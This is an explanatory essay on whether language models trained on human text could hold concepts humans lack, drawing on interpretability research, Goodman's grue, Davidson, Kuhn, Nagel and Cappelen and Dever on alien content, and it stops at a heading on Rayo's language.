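# Could an AI trained on human language have concepts that humans lack?

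## What does it mean for a concept to be missing from human language?

A language model is a computer program that learns to continue text by training on a vast quantity of human writing. The training rewards good predictions, whichever categories the model uses to make them, so the model may not sort the world as the people who wrote the text did. The philosophy of language and the study of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, both bear on whether a model could have categories that no human language expresses and whether people could come to understand them.

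In a small example from medical imaging, neural networks can tell from a photograph of a healthy retina whether it belongs to a man or a woman, which ophthalmologists cannot do. One network that Poplin and colleagues trained on nearly 1.8 million images scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, according to a comparison in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. To find out what such a network might be using, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, built one from 4,746 images, studied visualisations of what drove its answers, and wrote down 14 hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new images, and five of those held up again on another 400. Male eyes had longer blood vessels, with more nodes and more branches. The vessels also covered more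 of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for these differences. After a brief session, the ophthalmologists did far better than before, when they had done no better than chance or a group of non-experts.

The doctors already had the words "male", "vessel" and "darker", but they didn't know that these go together. The study also did not establish that the network relies on those five differences, because Delavari and colleagues used the visualisations to generate hypotheses, not to determine how the network works. The network may still be sorting retinas partly by something nobody has described.

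### Three grades of missing concept

Here, a concept is a way of sorting or representing things, which a thinker or system can reuse in many situations. A conceptual scheme is the whole set of concepts through which a person, culture, theory or machine represents the world. Philosophers still dispute what concepts are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives mental representations, abilities and abstract objects as the main options, but we can set that dispute aside for now.

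Before asking whether an AI could have concepts that humans lack, we need to decide whether a concept must be human by definition. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a paper on extracting concepts from language models, defines a concept as a hidden variable whose values each correspond to a "distinct, human-interpretable semantic attribute", such as tense or sentiment. That definition rules out machine concepts beyond human interpretation, whatever the evidence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues require only a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts, and they allow that some such units have no natural human description. Their definition is better here because it leaves open whether an AI could have concepts that humans lack.

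A concept can be missing from a language in the sense that it has no word of its own, yet still be easy to convey in existing words. This is an *unnamed concept*. For example, English has no noun for "things to sell at a garage sale", a category that someone moving house might think about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science takes this example from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. If people need an unnamed concept often enough, they may coin a word for it, as they did with "doomscroll".

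A *learnable new concept* is one that existing words do not adequately state but that people can acquire through examples, practice or new terms. Children seem to acquire the concept of natural number this way. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues, in an influential account, that a child who learns this concept can then think things that no combination of the child's earlier concepts would have captured. Some people may deny that there are learnable new concepts. If learning a concept always meant combining old ones, every learnable concept would be merely an unnamed one. Carey's account is a reason to think that learning can do more than combine old concepts.

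There is no sharp border between the two grades. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, gloss the Dutch *gezelligheid* as warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in a social setting, which probably gives an English speaker most of the meaning. The Korean *jeong* is an affection that develops only over time and through experience, sometimes with hate mixed in, and they think the word "affection" does not fully convey it. A reader of that description knows roughly what *jeong* is, but perhaps could not yet recognise it across a dinner table.

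An *ungraspable concept* is one that no human could acquire by any means. No one can give an example that readers would understand, because they would then have grasped the concept. At most, people can describe such a concept from the outside. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) notes in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that many animals have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in the retina, so plumage that looks dull to people may stand out vividly to a potential mate. People can work out that the bird sees a contrast without seeing it themselves. Even this is not an ungraspable concept. People lack the bird's experience, but they could presumably sort the feathers as the bird does by using an instrument that measures reflected light.

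In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund imagines a more extreme case, a language with infinitely many sentences, one for each set of ways the world might be. No sentence in the language has any internal structure. Human minds are too limited to speak it. Eklund allows that one might doubt whether any mind could, and Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a conceptual scheme that can't be translated makes no sense.

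People's failure to understand a concept is weak evidence that they can't learn it. The ophthalmologists had spent their careers looking at retinas without seeing the difference between male and female ones, but they learned to see it after a short lesson.

### Grue

Some concepts are easy to state and yet no person would ever think with them. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Let *t* be some future date. Then:

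> A thing is *grue* if it is examined before *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so each one is evidence for both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Yet the two generalisations conflict over any emerald first examined after *t*, which would have to be blue to be grue. Nobody expects it to be blue, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why not.

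The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that the definition of "green" can too. He introduced a partner word, "bleen", for things examined before *t* that are blue and things not so examined that are green. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, otherwise bleen". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of logical form favours "green". Goodman concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, that we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions in the past. W. V. Quine added the evolutionary explanation that green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive.

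Neither explanation automatically applies to a machine. It has no evolutionary ancestors, and it has only the entrenchment it absorbs from its training data. It might therefore settle on grue-like categories that people would never consider. A model trained on human writing may, however, absorb a great deal of entrenchment, since people write "green" constantly and "grue" hardly ever.

Grue also shows a problem with the three grades, which is that people may be unable to use a concept even if they can define it in plain words. By the definitions above, a grue-like category without a name is merely unnamed, since existing words state it in full. But Eklund points out that such predicates could be so strange that people would be unable to learn them in practice, even though logically they are predicates like any other. Grue has two clauses, and a category with ten thousand clauses of the same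 sort would be just as definable, but no person could sort anything by it.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

The usual picture of the problem is a diagram that Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew in 2022. One circle, H, contains what humans represent, and another, M, contains what a machine represents. The overlap holds what both share, H − M is what only humans have, and M − H is what only the machine has. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used the diagram to frame their attempt to teach chess grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero. They complain that most research on the insides of AI systems examines only the overlap.

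The diagram is helpful, but it assumes that concepts are separate, countable items and that one can tell when a machine concept in M is the same as a human concept in H. Hewitt and colleagues, who reproduce it, concede that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would probably differ on careful inspection. A machine's concept of sentiment, for example, is not quite a person's. If two concepts must match exactly to count as the same, the overlap may be nearly empty, and almost all of the machine's concepts fall in M − H. If a rough match is enough, M − H shrinks, perhaps to very little. The size of M − H therefore depends on how close a match is required, and the diagram gives no rule for deciding that.

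A second difficulty is that Schut and colleagues use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. Before the retina study, people did not know that male eyes have longer vessels. If M and H are read as knowledge, that fact might have been in M − H, even though every concept in it was already in H.

M − H also doesn't distinguish between the three grades. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, and answer that a long description is a poor substitute for a word, since it would be tedious to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one. That is a fair point about convenience, but they also grant that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, if at length. If so, M − H would contain only unnamed concepts, and the more dramatic possibilities would be ruled out.

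### How a language model represents what it reads

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. During *pretraining* it does this across an enormous body of text. At each position the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to lower

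−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens),

a quantity that is small when the model gave the right token a high probability. The formula refers to tokens and to nothing else, so a model may use any internal categories that help. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the effect: the pressure to predict leads a model to group dissimilar inputs under abstractions that serve the task, and not all of these will correspond to human concepts.

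Between input and output the tokens pass through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds, for every token, a list of numbers called an *activation*, often several thousand numbers long. One can picture the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that responds to some property of the input, and many features seem to be directions in this space. On that view an activation *h* is approximately a weighted sum,

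*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …,

where each *f* is a direction and each *a* is the strength with which the corresponding feature is present. If some direction stands for the colour blue, researchers can measure how far an activation points that way, and they can add more of the direction to see whether the model's output becomes bluer. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly so, and many researchers suspect that models exploit this to store far more features than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a direction, and regard it as an approximation that works in some settings.

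Most models then go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes whole answers and a scoring procedure rates each one. The score may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This ties the model less closely to human writing than pretraining does, because pretraining corrects the model at every token towards what a person wrote. A score for the final result can reward a route to it that no person would have written.

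### Features and concepts

Having a feature requires less than having a concept. English speakers reliably hear /r/ and /l/ as different categories, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a listener can do this without any representation of /r/ that could be used in deliberate thought. A small child, for example, hears the difference without having any thoughts about it.

Machines can detect patterns that people cannot perceive. Buckner discusses experiments by Ilyas and colleagues on *adversarial examples*, which are images altered so slightly that they look unchanged to a person but still fool a network. Networks trained only on such images classified ordinary photographs well, so the patterns that fooled them carried real information and were not just noise that the networks had memorised.

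A pattern can predict well and still be an artefact of the equipment, so Buckner cautions against concluding that the networks had discovered properties people can't perceive. A lens flare, for example, is produced by the camera, but it still shows where the light was coming from. During a stay in Germany, Buckner got the visual aura of a migraine when cycling through one particular forest and at no other time, so the aura perfectly predicted being in the forest without being a feature of it. To help identify artefacts, Buckner proposes looking for the same pattern with several different methods and checking whether intervening on it changes anything in the world.

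Researchers often look for features in language models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *From Found to Designed* (2026) reports that only a fraction of these features consistently reappear after retraining, and concludes that they "fall far short of human concepts". Some of the features may be products of the tool rather than patterns in the model.

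For a learned pattern to be a concept, the system must be able to reuse it in thought. Under one version of this requirement, Gareth Evans's generality constraint, someone who can think that birds fly and has the concept of swimming can also think that birds swim. A machine can meet the requirement, whether or not its thoughts are conscious, if it can combine the pattern with others and draw conclusions from it in situations unlike those where the pattern first proved useful.

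Much of the dispute over machine concepts is about whether a concept has to be available for reasoning. If any pattern that predicts well counts as a concept, then machines very probably have concepts that people lack, and the retinal network may be one such machine. If a concept does have to be available for reasoning, the retinal network has none, because it can only use its pattern to choose between two labels. Language models are much harder to judge, because a direction that is active while a model reads a contract can be active again while it writes a computer program, and can affect every token that follows.

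## Does the idea of an untranslatable conceptual scheme make sense?

Presumably nobody could translate Eklund's language of unstructured sentences into English. Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that people cannot make sense of an untranslatable scheme. If he is right, it is hard to see what an ungraspable concept would be, and there would be little point in asking whether a machine has one.

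Davidson opposed views that had a wide following. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics so unlike that of English that the two cannot be "calibrated". Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, wrote that scientists in different traditions live in different worlds. Davidson points out that Whorf uses English to convey what Hopi sentences mean, and that Kuhn describes the old science very well in the vocabulary of the new. The metaphor of different points of view has a similar problem. Two points of view differ only if both can be placed on a common map, which incomparable schemes are supposed to lack.

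### Schemes as languages

Davidson accepts that having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language. People with different schemes must speak different languages, but speakers of different languages may share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other. Davidson therefore identifies a scheme with a set of intertranslatable languages, so English and French, for example, would express the same scheme. Translation fails totally if no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partially if some sentences can be translated and others cannot.

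Suppose explorers find creatures making noises that nobody can translate. One way to rule out a completely untranslatable language is to say that whatever convinces the explorers that the noises are untranslatable is equally a reason to think they are not speech. Davidson believes something like this is true, but thinks it needs an argument, because assuming it from the start would simply make translatability part of the definition of a language.

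A chain of translators doesn't help either. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly. Anyone who relied on one AI system to explain the concepts of another would have the same worry.

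### Organising and fitting

If a language need not be translatable, something else must make it a language. A common answer is that it stands in the right relation to reality or experience. This answer separates a conceptual scheme from uninterpreted content, a division Davidson calls a dogma of empiricism. People who accept the division usually say the scheme either organises or fits the content.

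You can organise a wardrobe by arranging the clothes in it, but you would be baffled if told to leave the clothes alone and organise the wardrobe itself. Only a collection of things can be organised, and to find out that a foreign language organises them differently, we must be able to pick out the same things ourselves. Davidson accepts that one language may have a simple predicate that no predicate of another language matches, but we can tell this only because the two languages have so many objects in common. The same problem arises for the idea that a language organises experience. If experience consists of events such as stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe, then a language for sorting those events must already be very like English.

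We compare whole sentences with the evidence, so it is whole sentences that fit it. A theory can fit all the evidence so far and still be false, so believers in schemes must mean all possible evidence, past, present and future. But according to Davidson, a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. The idea of fitting the evidence then adds nothing to the idea of being true, and an alternative scheme is one that is "largely true but not translatable".

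To show that this makes no sense, Davidson turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who set a test for theories of truth known as Convention T. A satisfactory theory of truth for a language must entail, for every sentence of that language, a statement of the form

> *s* is true if and only if *p*,

where a name or description of the sentence replaces *s* and a translation of the sentence into our own language replaces *p*. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. (An English sentence serves as its own translation.) Davidson thinks that Convention T embodies our best intuition about how we use the concept of truth, and it depends on translation. If a sentence is untranslatable, there is nothing to write on the right-hand side. We therefore do not understand, Davidson concludes, what it would be for a scheme to be true and yet untranslatable.

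This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, imagines a linguist who has mastered a language called Alien, which does not translate into English. Alien has a predicate, T, which speakers attach to the names of sentences. They can assert that a sentence is T exactly when they can assert the sentence itself. The English word "true" works in the same way, so the linguist has every reason to regard T as the Alien word for "true", despite being unable to state any Alien sentence's truth conditions in English. If so, people have a general concept of truth that applies even to sentences they cannot translate.

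Sankey also finds a tension in Davidson's own position. Davidson allows that a few sentences of a foreign language may resist translation. Either such a sentence or its negation is presumably true, but we cannot say so if our concept of truth covers only what we can translate. English speakers might add words to English until it could express the sentence, but if the sentence is true, it was already true before they added them.

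Sankey's linguist has to be able to learn Alien. The example shows that people could recognise truth in an untranslatable language they had learned, but it doesn't directly apply to a language like Eklund's, which nobody could learn.

### Charity

The argument about partial failure begins with how anybody comes to understand a stranger. Suppose a ketch, a kind of two-masted boat, sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl differs from a ketch in where the smaller mast stands, so your friend may have mistaken one for the other. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you and has made no mistake about the boat.

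Interpreters of an unknown language have this problem with every sentence. Davidson supposes that they can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. But whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly correct, by the interpreter's own standards, and to assign meanings on that assumption. If someone assents to a sentence when and only when it is raining, the sentence probably means that it is raining. This policy, the *principle of charity*, allows interpreters to conclude that a speaker is mistaken, particularly when the mistake is easy to explain, but not that the speaker is wrong about nearly everything. Davidson considers charity necessary because interpretation cannot begin without it.

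Some differences will remain even after the interpreter has been as charitable as possible. If a speaker insists that whales are fish, she may have a false belief about whales, or her concept of fish may include any finned animal living in the sea. An interpreter can translate her either way by adjusting the rest of the interpretation, and Davidson holds that neither evidence nor general principle can force the choice. Partial failure of translation therefore gives no clear sense to the idea of a different scheme, because what looks like a different concept could equally be interpreted as a different opinion.

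Adopting new words does not show that people have adopted new concepts. Davidson imagines a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to stop talking about emotions and thoughts and talk about physiological states instead. People might obey but mean by the new phrases exactly what they meant by the old ones.

### What Davidson concludes

Davidson explicitly rejects the conclusion that all thinkers share a single scheme, because if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one. He gives up the idea of a scheme set against an uninterpreted reality, but he keeps objective truth. Whether a sentence is true depends on the language it belongs to, but this is a familiar fact about words and doesn't threaten objectivity.

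Davidson concludes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that other thinkers had concepts or beliefs radically different from our own. This is a claim about what an interpreter could find out. It implies that there are no such thinkers only if we also assume that a difference nobody could detect is no difference at all. Sankey accuses Davidson of relying on an assumption of this kind, by confusing what makes something a language with how we could tell that it is one. People can recognise a code as a code before breaking it, and can recognise the script of a dead language before anyone can read it.

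Those examples are less persuasive than they look, because we already know that people write codes and inscriptions, and we wouldn't know anything like that about noises from Pluto. Still, Sankey is right that something could be a language even if we couldn't tell that it was.

Davidson's argument counts only against concepts that humans could not grasp, and mainly against the idea of a whole language that we could not understand. It allows for unnamed concepts, since one language may lack a predicate that another has. It also allows for new concepts that humans can learn. Davidson's example is simultaneity as relativity theory defines it, an idea so important that adding it gave a whole science a new look. He calls such examples legitimate, but they are not extreme enough to show that there are schemes we can't translate.

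### Planets and phlogiston

In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both used the word "incommensurable" to describe the relation between successive scientific theories. Kuhn (1983) recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that each of them thought it impossible to define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other. Kuhn's original notion also covered differences of method and observation. *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993) recounts that Kuhn later narrowed the notion to local failures of translation between groups of terms. On this later view, most of the vocabulary of two rival theories means the same in both.

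Names of kinds, such as "dog", "gold" and "planet", cause the trouble. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, proposes that two such terms cannot apply to the same thing unless one kind includes the other (the no-overlap principle). A dog can also be an animal, but it can't also be a cat. If people found a creature that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redesign part of their classification rather than just add a word for it.

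Followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, while followers of Copernicus counted the earth but not the sun or the moon. Both counted Mars. The two kinds overlap and neither includes the other, so by Kuhn's principle no single vocabulary can contain both as kinds. Kuhn concludes that a Ptolemaic astronomer has no sentence that means what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun".

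Judged by the three grades, this shows less than it seems to. English speakers can list all of Ptolemy's planets as "the sun, the moon and the five planets visible to the naked eye", so English seems to lack only a word for the old concept. Kuhn could answer that the list leaves out what made the seven a kind, since astronomers expected what they learned about some of them to hold for the others. Most people would not generalise over the list in that way, just as they would not generalise over grue things. Kuhn's example of French words for floor coverings, such as *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, is weaker. No French sentence using only one of these words is true in exactly the cases where "the cat sat on the mat" is, but a French speaker could presumably cover those cases by joining the words with "or".

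Phlogiston is a better example because its terms depend on one another for their meaning. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn because they contain a substance called phlogiston, which they give off as they burn. On this view, a burning metal lost its phlogiston and left behind a powder called a calx. Modern chemists think that nearly the reverse happens, and that the metal combines with oxygen to form the calx. The earlier chemists also spoke of "dephlogisticated air", in which things burned particularly well because air without phlogiston could absorb a lot of it.

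A translator might start by translating "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen". Sankey notes that the phrase does sometimes refer to oxygen, and many of the old sentences are then sensible and even true. But the phrase means air without phlogiston, so the translator also needs a word for phlogiston. No substance is both released by burning metals and leaves oxygen behind when removed from ordinary air. Removing nitrogen from air leaves mostly oxygen, but burning metals don't release nitrogen. So any word the translator chooses will turn some sentences into nonsense.

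The words used to explain phlogiston have changed meaning too. Phlogiston was the "principle" of inflammability, roughly an ingredient that made things able to burn. In *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, Kindi (2017) sets out Kuhn's view that "principle" has since lost all its chemical meaning, while "element" has taken on new functions. In the old theory, each of these terms conveyed several things at once. Replacing them one at a time with modern words or phrases breaks the connections between them.

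Yet anyone can learn in a few minutes roughly what phlogiston was supposed to be. They learn the new word together with the claims in which it occurs, without finding an old word that means the same. So phlogiston seems to be a learnable concept for speakers of modern English. One could try to reclassify it as an unnamed concept by defining it as whatever plays the role the old theory describes, but the definition would have to use "principle" in a sense that modern English has lost.

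People who know only an older theory can also have difficulty understanding a newer one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn held that scientists could make and understand certain statements only after a particular theory had appeared. In the older vocabulary, those statements were nonsense. If a machine developed its own theory, people might likewise have no words for its claims until they had learned the theory.

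### Learning a language without translating it

Hilary Putnam, another critic of Kuhn, objected that it is incoherent to call Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Sankey replies that translation fails only between the special vocabularies of two theories. English contains the vocabularies of both phlogiston theory and modern chemistry, and a historian can use the rest of English to explain both and to show that the vocabulary of one can't define the terms of the other. This is a good reply, but it brings Kuhn closer to Davidson. The breakdown Sankey describes is small and occurs against a background of shared language, and Davidson had said that we can be clear about breakdowns of that kind.

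The larger disagreement is over whether understanding requires translation. Children learn their first language with no other language to translate it into, and adults can learn a second one by immersion. People who are fluent in two languages do not translate in their heads as they talk. Kuhn says that learning an incommensurable vocabulary produces "bilinguals, not translators", and that bilinguals have to keep track of which community they are talking to. According to Kindi, Kuhn at first hoped that translation would let scientists overcome incommensurability, and only later came to regard untranslatability as the mark of it.

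Baldino (2007), in *Incommensurability and Interpretation*, argues that someone who accepts the principle of charity can say all this. Charity rules out interpreting people as wrong about nearly everything. But Kuhn claimed that scientists with incommensurable theories fail to interpret each other, not that they interpret each other in that way. An interpreter may sincerely try to match a stranger's sentences with observable facts but lack the concepts needed to observe the relevant ones. Someone who doesn't understand cricket can't see everything an enthusiast sees at a match, even from an equally good seat, until they learn the game. Once interpreters have learned the other point of view from scratch, which Baldino calls "going native", they can be as charitable as Davidson requires.

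Sankey also objects to applying charity to scientific theories, because many past theories were profoundly wrong. An interpreter who made as many of the phlogiston chemists' claims as possible come out true would misread them. This objection is less damaging than Baldino's, since Davidson allows for errors that an interpreter can explain, and a chemist's never having heard of oxygen would explain his errors.

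Baldino's argument seems right, and it shows that charity does not rule out concepts an interpreter lacks at the outset. But people can learn a language from scratch because their minds are much like those of its speakers. A child can learn any human language, but nobody has shown that a child or an adult could learn every possible language. Kuhn, Sankey and Baldino have defended new concepts that people can learn, so a defence of concepts that people cannot grasp would need a different argument.

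### People whose mental age never passes nine

In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could possibly conceive. Edward (2009) explains the terms in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it now but could learn to, so snow is possibly conceivable for that person. "We" are beings whose mental faculties are roughly on the level of Nagel's own. Nagel thinks anyone who holds the view he rejects is a kind of idealist, because it makes what exists depend on what our minds can conceive, and he names Davidson as an example.

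Nagel argues that people with a permanent mental age of nine will never understand some truths, because they can't acquire the necessary concepts. We can imagine beings who are as far above us as we are above them, so there may be truths that we will never understand either. A piece in The New York Review of Books makes the same point with a dog that can't understand calculus, and suggests that a more advanced physics might likewise need concepts that are beyond us.

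Edward replies that this explains only why it is intuitive to believe in such truths. Davidson had a reason for going against intuition, his appeal to Tarski, which Nagel does not discuss. This is a fair criticism of Nagel's text, but Nagel's example is stronger than Edward allows. Suppose one of the permanent nine-year-olds became a philosopher and repeated Davidson's argument. She would say that her people have no grasp of truth beyond what they can translate into their own language, so the idea of truths beyond it makes no sense. She would be wrong, because there are truths of calculus. If the argument fails for her, Davidson needs to explain why it works for us.

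Davidson could concede a little here and keep most of his view. The nine-year-olds understand most of what other adults say about food, weather and furniture, so their difficulty with calculus is confined to one part of what adults talk about. The philosopher among them could also truthfully say that she was in no position to judge what the concepts of calculus are. If Davidson's conclusion is only about what interpreters can judge, it may be true for her people and for us, but it still allows for concepts that interpreters can't grasp.

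Edward has another way to reconcile Davidson's view with things we could never conceive. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves, and demonstrate on the board. The child has every concept in the explanation, including king and move, but can't follow it and never will. Similarly, superior beings might state truths that someone could translate into English, although no human would understand the translation. Davidson can therefore deny that any truths are untranslatable and still admit that we could never grasp some of them.

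The chess example shows that someone can have the words for an idea without understanding it, just as a grue-like category with ten thousand clauses shows that someone can have the words for a category without being able to sort things by it. The chess example is harder to reconcile with Davidson's principle of charity. His interpreters assign meanings by asking what they themselves believe is true when the speaker holds a sentence true, and they have no opinion about a sentence they cannot understand. They would have to translate it from the meanings of its parts, learned from simpler sentences. That may work for superior beings whose language builds up from simple sentences, but it could not work for Eklund's language, because its sentences have no parts.

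### Representations that are not sentences

Davidson's argument is about speakers. An interpreter begins with the sentences that someone holds true, and Convention T tests theories about the truth of sentences. A direction in a neural network's activations is not a sentence, so the network can't hold it true and we can't translate it in Tarski's sense. The retinal network has no language at all, so the argument doesn't rule out that it sorts eyes in a way foreign to us.

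Davidson would probably answer that such a network has no concepts. He holds that nobody could lose the ability to speak a language and still be able to think, and he identifies schemes with languages because he sees no separate role for a mind with categories of its own. Kuhn came to disagree, and in his later work he describes a conceptual scheme as the way a mental module operates. A creature needs this module before it can have any beliefs, and the module determines which beliefs it can have. Kuhn thinks that the module exists before language, that animals have it too, and that it presumably evolved first for the senses. If a concept is a reusable way of sorting or representing things, Kuhn's account is the better guide, because it doesn't require language for having concepts.

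One part of Davidson's argument does apply to machines, and it makes foreign concepts easier to accept. He says we can make sense of two languages classifying things differently when both classify the same objects. People and the retinal network classify the same photographs. Researchers can list which photographs the network groups together and compare the list with a doctor's, so the claim that the two sort differently is clear.

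Language models are a mixed case because they have internal states that are not sentences but also produce sentences that people can read. Most of what a model writes in English means what it would mean if a person had written it, so translation does not fail completely. Where a model uses a word oddly, Davidson's question about the whales comes up again, and the model's output may not show whether it has an unusual concept or a false belief. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, evidence that Davidson's interpreters do not have. Even that might not decide the question if Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is correct, because rival translations could then fit all the evidence, and no fact would make one of them right.

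## What might a machine's contents be like if they differed from ours?

Whether a model's words mean what ours do depends on what gives words their meaning. Paul Grice held that a speaker's words mean what the speaker intends to communicate. According to Saul Kripke, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers, each of whom picked up the name from an earlier one, leads back to him. David Lewis thought that a community gives its sentences meaning through a convention of trying to say only what is true and trusting others to do the same. Philosophers developed these theories, which they call *metasemantics*, with people in mind. A language model may have no intentions and may be unable to take part in a convention of trust.

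Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider what follows if the theories of what fixes meaning don't fit AI. Something else might fix what an AI's outputs mean. The outputs might also have *alien content*, which means that what they convey has no match in human language. Either of these could be true without the other. For example, an unfamiliar mechanism might still produce familiar meanings.

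Their example of an unfamiliar mechanism involves GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained largely on an archive of web pages called Common Crawl. They suggest that the way the archive extracts and stores text may help determine what GPT-3's sentence "snow is white" means. But there must be some limit to what can determine meaning. If Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals, Alex has not discovered an alien way of meaning things.

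Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with Alex's claim by comparing meaning to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures with no banks or jobs could have one by bartering less, but not by all needing haircuts. Similarly, if the content of a sentence is the conditions under which it is true, whatever fixes content must be able to connect sentences with different situations, and quartz crystals don't do that. The suggestion about Common Crawl seems to have a similar problem, because nobody has explained how rules for storing web pages could connect a sentence with white snow rather than grey snow.

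Eklund also raises the simpler possibility that people talk as if AI systems have contents only because it is convenient, but then sets it aside.

### Content that nothing in human language matches

Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Analysts feed an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and it finds a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite or a disease nobody has named yet, but Cappelen and Dever think it might also be a cause that doesn't fit categories such as "disease" and "violence", so people would hardly know what kind of thing to look for.

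Even then, people would know that the system was sorting things by whether they have the factor. They might learn to sort them the same way from enough examples. If they could, the factor would be a learnable new concept.

A system that makes maps could be harder for people to interpret. Ordinary maps differ from sentences in that, on many maps, the absence of blue indicates the absence of water, whereas leaving the word "wet" out of a sentence doesn't indicate that anything is dry. Eklund, in *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, reports that the philosopher Michael Rescorla concludes from this difference that maps do not apply predicates to things as sentences do. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI free to redesign its own maps. It might blend distance, time and political relations, and make the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually people might not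 recognise the results as maps.

Cappelen and Dever argue that even when a model writes grammatical English, its sentences may not have their usual English meanings. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", the sentence might express a complicated constraint on probabilities or an instruction to update a record, rather than a claim that is true or false.

Followers of Quine and Davidson might reply that an interpreter can always produce some translation. One answer is that interpreters might see that a system was sorting objects intelligently and still find that none of their own categories matched. Davidson could accept much of this, since he allowed for local mismatches between languages. A more fundamental answer is that Davidson's interpreters work out what speakers mean by assuming that the speakers have beliefs, and a machine may have no beliefs. But this possibility also makes it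 harder to be sure that the machine has contents at all, which weakens the case for alien ones.

If people can't translate a machine's content, they might still find one of their own that serves a similar purpose. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so "I am in pain" is not a translation, but a listener who took it that way would understand well enough. Cappelen and Dever call this *bridging*, and apply it to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human being. Nobody can give that rule to a machine that has no concept of injury. But the machine might have another concept whose meaning depends on facts about human flourishing, and people could try to state a rule using that concept.

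### Eklund's three kinds

Eklund divides these cases into three kinds:

- **Odd predicates.** The language has words like "grue", which group things in ways that people find unnatural. The words still work grammatically as predicates. The unknown cause of death would be an example.
- **Unfamiliar logical categories.** The language has sentences that are true or false, but their parts are not names, predicates or anything else found in human languages.
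- **No truth conditions.** The language has nothing that is true or false, only something that takes the place of sentences.

Eklund thinks that languages with odd predicates are plainly possible, and that some human languages may well contain a few. He doesn't count such languages as alien, because they differ from English only in which properties they have words for. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he discusses a language invented by Jorge Luis Borges that has no noun for the moon but has a verb, "to moon". This language is strange, but it still uses a familiar grammatical category, the verb.

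A sentence can also lack truth conditions without being very alien. Expressivist philosophers hold that moral sentences express attitudes rather than describe facts. They may be wrong, but their view is easy enough to understand. Eklund thinks it would be much stranger if something described the world in much the way an ordinary statement does and yet had no truth conditions.

### Rayo's language

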